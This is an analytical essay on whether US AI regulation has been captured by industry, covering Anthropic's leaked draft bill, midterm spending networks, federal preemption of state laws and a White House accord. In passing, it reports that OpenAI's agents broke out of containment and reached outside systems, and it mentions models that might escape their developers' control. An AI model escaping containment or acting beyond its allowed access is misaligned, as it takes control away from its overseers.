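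Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft translated the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. The thresholds came from California law. He pointed out that a judge could also halt a company's internal use of a model, and that companies would have to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic promised to clarify the states' role and was looking for ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

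Anthropic did write the bill, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that business interests had won out over safety. Anthropic had also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But the bill didn't match Andreessen's version of regulatory capture, because the framework behind it applied only to the largest developers, and any protection it gave Anthropic was from the government.

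Part of it has a less cynical explanation. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company with that experience might want a judge to protect it from an angry president, and Bullock thought even someone who takes safety seriously could justify limits on emergency shutdowns for this reason. That experience doesn't explain nearly as well why the bill would have overridden state disclosure laws.

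Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November Amodei proposed that federal law set only minimum requirements and leave states free to be stricter. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm under ordinary law (InfoCom, 2026, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*). His critics can fairly claim some credit. The draft became public only because somebody leaked it, which suggests that publicity is a good defence against this sort of capture.

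### Capture by preventing rules

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, defines capture as the way special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". This includes preventing rules as well as writing them, but Andreessen assumes that captured rules are too strict.

Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about a lack of rules than about strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about the capture of American AI policy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The way of influencing policy they mentioned most often was companies setting the agenda (in 15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9).

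The study relies on the opinions of only 17 people, interviewed before most of the state laws existed. Their answers can show which kinds of influence insiders notice, but not how much each kind changed the laws.

Leading the Future, the network of committees that Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, while Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million between them.

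Both sides have funding from the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers applies to both networks. In Leading the Future, the Baptists are sincere libertarians and the bootleggers are investors in AI companies.

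The networks' biggest fight was over Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June despite that advantage. Anyone considering a similar law would almost certainly see the race as a warning, even if the money didn't decide it.

After that the campaign went badly for Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Of the 48 candidates the group backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats, so that record is weak evidence of its influence. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Public First won 10 of its 17 races. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race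 for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

However, blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, because a lobby needs only 41 senators or the president on its side. A bill generally needs 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they would have to win over at least four Republicans, and then Trump could veto the bill.

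### Overriding the states

A company that dislikes state AI laws can also ask the federal government to override them, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has so far refused. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

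The task force won its first case without a ruling on the merits. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, which mainly covered systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In May the governor signed a milder replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

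Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, said at a December debate that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. That burden is the second test for capture, and a law like Colorado's, which applied to many companies that only used AI, plausibly meets it. The argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties don't reach small businesses. The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the trade group's own assumptions.

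At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Congress has options between fifty sets of state rules and one weak federal set. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would override only weaker state laws. With this kind of federal minimum, a company that captured Congress would still have to deal with state lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany. It would also face fifty definitions of "stricter", so Schruers's complaint wouldn't disappear.

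### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor and no testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

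The accord doesn't burden small companies, since they didn't sign it. But it gives six of the largest AI companies a forum for writing the industry's standards. If a government or a large customer later made those standards compulsory, start-ups would have to follow rules written by their biggest competitors. That would be much closer to Andreessen's cartel than anything in SB 53, even though the accord came from an administration that opposes AI regulation.

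Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its promises could put the public at risk. Voluntary rules usually have this weakness, because the company whose promises matter most is also the most likely to break them.

### Which rules does the charge fit?

| Rule | Who drafted it | Does it burden small rivals? | Industry reaction | Weaker than the public case requires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
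| Altman's 2023 licensing idea | OpenAI's chief executive proposed it | Probably, unless it exempted them | Divided | Depends on the licence |
| SB 1047 | A legislator and safety groups | Only indirectly | Mostly opposed | Somewhat, after amendments |
| SB 53 | A legislator, using experts' advice | No | Divided | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Legislators, then the governor | No | The largest AI companies accepted the final version | Yes, after the rewrite |
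| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | No | Other companies had little part in it | Yes |
| Preemption with no federal standard | The White House and its allies in Congress | No, it removes burdens | Trade groups in favour | Yes |
| White House accord | The White House and the companies | Not yet | Six large companies signed | Yes |

Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture best fits the licensing idea, which no American government adopted. The fourth column matters more than he allows, because the most common fault in the other rules is weakness. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is tiny wouldn't consider weakness a fault, so the answers in that column depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is. But Anthropic's draft was weak even by the company's own standards. Anthropic says in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone, which is most of what SB 53 requires, is no longer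 enough.

Accelerationists have a stronger argument that groups other than AI companies might capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists, all of whom have more practice at lobbying than AI companies do. Each of these groups could press a general AI agency to forbid whatever competes with its members. A medical association might sincerely worry about patients and also want to protect doctors' income by keeping software from giving diagnoses. Yandle's division of regulation's supporters into sincere Baptists and self-interested bootleggers makes such mixed motives easy to forget.

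This argument is strongest against a single agency with power over every use of AI. It is much weaker against a law limited to models that might help build a biological weapon or escape their developers' control, because auditors are the only profession that earns its living from preventing those things.
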